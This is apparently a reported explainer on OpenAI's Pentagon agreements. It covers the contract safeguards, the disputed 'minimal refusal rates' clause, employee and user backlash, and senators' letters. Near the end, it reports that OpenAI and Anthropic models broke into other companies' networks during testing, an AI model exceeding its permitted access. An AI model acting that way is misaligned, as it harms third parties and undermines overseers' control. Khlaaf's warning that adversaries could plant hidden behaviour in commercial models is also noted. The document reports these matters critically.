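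OpenAI also did not quote the clause that gives it this discretion. If the department may use the system for all lawful purposes and the model refuses a lawful request, it is unclear from the published text whether OpenAI has broken the contract. In ruling against Anthropic, the appeals court majority found that the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions, along with the contract dispute, could make it unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers. If the majority's view stands, a company that uses its safety stack to block military work risks the same treatment as Anthropic.

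OpenAI's staff are supposed to provide another check. The company promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". The Intercept found that the February amendment describes the engineers' job as helping government employees set up and use the system. The engineers may well notice misuse, but policing the project is a different job, and nothing published gives them or the safety researchers authority to stop a use.

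Finally, OpenAI can terminate the agreement if the department violates it. The company describes this as an ordinary right under any contract and does not expect to need it. It would first have to learn of a violation, probably from its own classifiers or staff. A use that crosses a red line without breaking the narrower clause would not be a violation. Pulling out would also hurt OpenAI, as Anthropic's experience shows, so the threat is most credible for a flagrant violation.

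### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI's promise not to supply models without guardrails came into question in September 2026, when The Intercept published part of P00003, the third modification of the pilot agreement. The document requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

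OpenAI and the government both signed a separate form on 6 February 2026 that records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in its lawsuit whether the document with the phrase was final, and the lawyer said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the government would send the "correct document" later.

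Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". By this account, the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The word "active" makes this weaker than OpenAI's denial, because the statement would also be true if the two sides had signed a contract containing the phrase on 6 February and replaced the phrase three weeks later.

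The signature form proves that both sides agreed to a document called P00003, but not that this text was attached to it. Drafts often carry the number of the document they are meant to become. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, none of the papers it received is marked as a draft, and a government lawyer initially vouched for this one. OpenAI's version is probably somewhat more likely, because the company would be taking a large risk by flatly denying a clause that a court case may soon make public. The government could settle the question by releasing a few pages. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, promised The Intercept a full explanation and then stopped replying. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports that the government has released the correct document.

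Both accounts agree that the Pentagon asked for such a model. The risk depends on what the model would stop refusing. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". The request may also have a more innocent explanation. The public ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes, and a model that refused every request mentioning weapons would frustrate soldiers even in a supply office. OpenAI could also train a model to refuse less and still run classifiers around it, but the model's refusals would then no longer provide a second check when a classifier misses something.

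The 27 February version, which covers the classified networks, has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. The public therefore cannot tell what replaced the disputed phrase, which problems the models are for, or how often they refuse requests.

The same version has a section called "System Oversight", which is also entirely blacked out. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it has for Google and xAI. OpenAI may have negotiated a safeguard that the other two companies did not, but the government has not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks, so the comparison is not fair. The hidden text could let OpenAI read flagged requests and block a user, or merely entitle the company to a regular meeting.

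## How was the deal received?

Few people outside the defence press paid much attention to the pilot agreement in June 2025. When OpenAI extended it to classified networks eight months later, some of its own staff objected publicly, users deleted ChatGPT, and seven senators wrote to its chief executive. The timing explains much of the difference. OpenAI announced the second deal hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, and the United States began its strikes on Iran hours later. The second deal also raised the prospect of domestic surveillance, which worries many people who have no opinion on defence contracts.

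### A quiet reception in June 2025

General newspapers led with OpenAI's change of mind about military work. The Independent's *OpenAI wins $200m defence contract for ‘warfighting’ AI* (2025) called the award "a major shift in policy", although OpenAI had dropped its military ban seventeen months earlier.

Breaking Defense focused more on what the award meant for CDAO. Important posts in the office were vacant after the change of president, and the Pentagon was rumoured to be considering cutting it or merging it with other innovation offices. Running a major contract "hardly guarantees CDAO's survival, but it helps", the site wrote. The contract's $200 million ceiling was only 2% of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed, so the company was presumably attracted by the government work that might follow.

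Supporters said little about whether the models were good enough. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, called the project a "major milestone", and a CDAO official called it a step towards adopting advanced AI faster. Breaking Defense made a better practical case, pointing out that defence staff must comply with a huge volume of badly worded regulations, which a language model can summarise in seconds. The Army had already used generative AI to draft purchasing documents and to turn presidential orders on aid to Ukraine into entries in its equipment-tracking system.

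The site also reported deep scepticism inside the department. Language models invented facts and failed simple logic puzzles, and the Marine Corps had told its people to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". These doubts were about the technology in general, since nobody had results from the pilot. The complaint about logic puzzles is now outdated, but the advice to check outputs is still sensible.

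No OpenAI employee appears to have criticised the award publicly in June or July 2025. Congress also offered little criticism. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth that September, but only about xAI, whose contract she considered "uniquely troubling". Her office said she had sent nothing about OpenAI, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*.

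### Had anyone vetted the models?

The most substantial dispute of 2025 was about testing. After CDAO announced all four companies' awards in July, DefenseScoop asked whether and how CDAO had checked the models before signing. An official replied that the department "will assess both the opportunities and risks" as part of the prototyping, and that it was following "risk management practices". DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that the official refused to elaborate and that OpenAI did not respond. The official's answer does not establish whether CDAO vetted the models before the awards, but it suggests that most of the vetting was still to come.

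Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of one of CDAO's predecessors, thought the office had mishandled an easy question. It could have promised to study how each company tests its models and tries to break them. Shanahan was happy for staff to experiment, but he argued that operational use requires confidence, which comes partly from the companies' results and partly from the government's ability to run its own tests. If a model made something up in an intelligence analysis or an operational plan, the consequences could be serious.

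Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than these awards had allowed, and that the models would probably fall short of the military's standards for critical systems. The Defense Department had also recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. Khlaaf thought that even starting with administrative tasks was risky, because small errors in them can accumulate and feed into military decisions. She also warned that outsiders might extract sensitive data from a model trained on it, and that an adversary might plant hidden behaviour in a commercial model before the military buys it.

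Khlaaf inferred a lack of testing from the timetable and from companies' public results, not from the department's test records. CDAO could reasonably reply that a prototype agreement is how the department finds out whether a model is good enough. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental contracts don't need a full assessment, but thought these did because the announcement referred to "critical national security challenges". Her argument is a strong reason not to rely on the models in operations, but a weaker reason not to sign a contract under which the department had committed only $2 million.

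The department has still not published test results showing how often a model gets an intelligence summary wrong. The checks on ChatGPT Mil that officials have described are necessary, but they concerned break-ins and leaks rather than accuracy.

### Staff and users object to the classified deal

OpenAI had expected trouble from its staff and spent months considering whether they would accept ChatGPT on GenAI.mil before adding it in February 2026, according to Semafor. Some employees favoured the move because they did not want to give Grok an advantage.

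The classified deal at the end of that month was much more divisive. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) reported that about 70 OpenAI employees had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter in solidarity with Anthropic. Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, put the number at nearly 100 within hours of the announcement. By 10 March, Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900 signatures from Google and OpenAI combined on what seems to be the same letter. It urged the companies' leaders to refuse to let the government use their AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

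Many of the OpenAI signatories signed the letter before the company announced its deal. They were supporting limits that OpenAI says it shares, so signing was not quite the same as opposing the contract. A few employees criticised it directly. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Leo Gao, who works on alignment, said OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and then added "window dressing". Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, announced on 7 March that she had resigned over the agreement (AFP's *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal*, 2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit.

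Users reacted more visibly. QuitGPT, a campaign to leave ChatGPT, claimed more than 2.5 million supporters in early March. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this total included people who had cancelled subscriptions, pledged to stop using the app, or only shared news of their boycott. The campaign had begun in January, before the deal.

App figures are better evidence of a reaction. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% after the announcement and downloads fell 13%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time. But uninstalls are normally few, so even a near-quadrupling may be a small share of ChatGPT's users, and the figure doesn't show how many came back.

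QuitGPT held a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that protesters chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked it on the street. Three days later, protesters in Washington displayed "killer robots" in front of the Capitol. Gemini was one of the alternatives QuitGPT recommended for its boycott (Euronews, 2026), even though Google had already accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms for GenAI.mil.

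### Altman's admission and his defence

On the Saturday after the deal, Altman conceded on X that it "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". In a memo to staff, quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI had been trying to calm things down but that the result "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He apologised for the timing and communication but continued to defend the deal itself.

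Altman argued that an agreement would ease the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry, which might otherwise end in the government coercing or even nationalising a laboratory. He also opposed the blacklisting of Anthropic. He said OpenAI would "look like geniuses" if the plan worked, and rushed and careless if it didn't. The plan has gone badly, at least for Anthropic, which the Pentagon formally blacklisted within days.

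Altman also argued that these decisions belong to the government. He was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected technology executives over a government answerable to Congress and voters. He told staff that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. The Pentagon similarly argued that a private company should not dictate national security policy. The argument is serious, and Khlaaf starts from a similar premise when she objects to companies making decisions in warfare that belong to states. But it is in tension with OpenAI's own red lines, which are a private company's limits on what an elected government may do. Altman acknowledged some of this tension when he said he would be "terrified" if the government decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable.

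The criticism led to new contract language on surveillance. On the Saturday, Mulligan said OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". By Monday the company had announced wording against deliberately tracking Americans with such data. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called this a significant improvement in the surveillance terms, but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees on surveillance before its talks failed. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The wording could equally mean that public pressure led the Pentagon to grant OpenAI something it had refused Anthropic in private talks.

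### What Congress asked, and what it was told

The democratic oversight Altman trusts can work only if Congress knows what it is overseeing. Senators questioned him on 12 March about surveillance and the use of AI in choosing and striking targets, according to Inside Telecom's *Sam Altman Meets D.C. Lawmakers to Defend OpenAI’s Pentagon Partnership*, and written demands followed.

On 23 March Warren (2026) sent Altman nine requests, with a deadline of 6 April. She wanted the signed agreement and every modification to it. She also asked:

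- whether data on Americans that the department collects incidentally, stores and later searches would count as "deliberate" surveillance;
- how much OpenAI's cleared staff can see of the queries and outputs on a classified network;
- whether OpenAI's safety researchers must be involved before a use, or may learn of it only afterwards;
- whether OpenAI would cut off the department's access if it crossed a red line.

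A second letter that day asked Hegseth how the terms he had offered Anthropic and OpenAI differed, whether he planned to change the department's policy on autonomous weapons, and how the department checks AI-generated targeting information.

Warren argued that the agreement might permit mass surveillance and weapons with little human control. She inferred this from the published clauses and outside lawyers' readings of them, and conceded that nobody could assess the safeguards without the full contract. Her complaint about secrecy is stronger. OpenAI has said that government rules bar it from publishing the whole contract because it concerns a classified system. That may explain why the public can't read it, but it doesn't explain why a senator on the Armed Services Committee had to request it by open letter.

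Two days after Warren's letter, six other Democratic senators wrote to OpenAI and five more companies. Warner, Gillibrand and colleagues (2026) supported military use of AI in principle and offered to receive sensitive details by classified courier. They asked practical questions, including whether a cleared engineer who sees misuse can warn company leaders who have no clearance, whether OpenAI would tell Congress about unlawful use, and whether the contract restricts it from doing so.

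On 6 July Warren wrote to Hegseth again, after the department announced classified agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI. She said the department had yet to give Congress or the public "any meaningful details" about how it planned to use the tools, or about its testing and safeguards. Despite earlier requests, it had disclosed nothing about the contracts' substance beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". The only evidence of success it had cited was that 1.3 million employees had used its AI tools in five months. Warren asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, and what testing the department does to compare models' accuracy. She sent questions to the other seven companies the same day, but not to OpenAI.

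Neither OpenAI nor the department appears to have published a reply to any of these letters. They may have replied privately, since the Pentagon says it responds to members of Congress directly. But in July Warren complained of the department's "continued refusal" and was still asking it for OpenAI's contract, which suggests that OpenAI had not sent her a copy. All seven senators were in the minority party, which cannot normally issue subpoenas on its own.

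In October, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, questioned the use of AI in military operations, citing a US strike on an Iranian school and a near-miss in which the military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They presented both as examples of AI misuse, though they wrote that the public had a right to know "if" a chatbot's faulty advice lay behind the school strike. These cases make the worry about reliability much more concrete, but nothing in them points to an OpenAI model.

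### What experts drew from the contract papers

The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported on the contract papers in September 2026, giving critics their first detailed look at the agreements. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped obtain the papers, is also an interested party because Warren's letters rely on its criticism of OpenAI's contract.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that the papers seemed to be the first explicit account of how closely the AI labs and the Pentagon work together. She described engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contract supports her description of close collaboration, since it allows OpenAI to place engineers in "warfighting support settings". Her description of what the systems are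 for is an inference, because the readable passages mention intelligence analysis and autonomous systems but do not describe a targeting tool built by OpenAI, and the government has blacked out many of the deliverables.

Goodfriend also argued that the companies' red lines look doubtful because the companies had already signed contracts covering "autonomous systems". That phrase can include a supply drone or a program that patches software, so signing the contracts did not necessarily contradict a ban on directing autonomous weapons. Nate Evans, OpenAI's spokesperson, answered that its tools support legitimate work such as cyber defence but refuse uses that cross the red lines.

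Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology was more concerned about the models' own behaviour. She said technology that had recently been "autonomously hacking websites" was now informing military decisions, and that the public deserved to know under what constraints. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. Outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon has configured and isolated its versions, so they cannot tell whether those versions could do the same.

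Khlaaf cited the same break-ins to question whether the companies should be forecasting risks for the Pentagon. She said that reporting on the dangers of their own products was a conflict of interest, and that their forecasts tend to favour speculative threats that suit their business. The contracts call for such forecasts but do not show that the department relies on them alone, and the developers probably know most about what their next models will do. The objection would be much weaker if the department published independent tests.

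Critics charge that OpenAI has drifted from its earlier commitments. This criticism requires less inference than the others, because OpenAI published both its old rules and its new ones. The company sees the change as a considered evolution. Defending the classified deal on X, Mulligan wrote that usage policies "on their own, are not a guarantee of anything".
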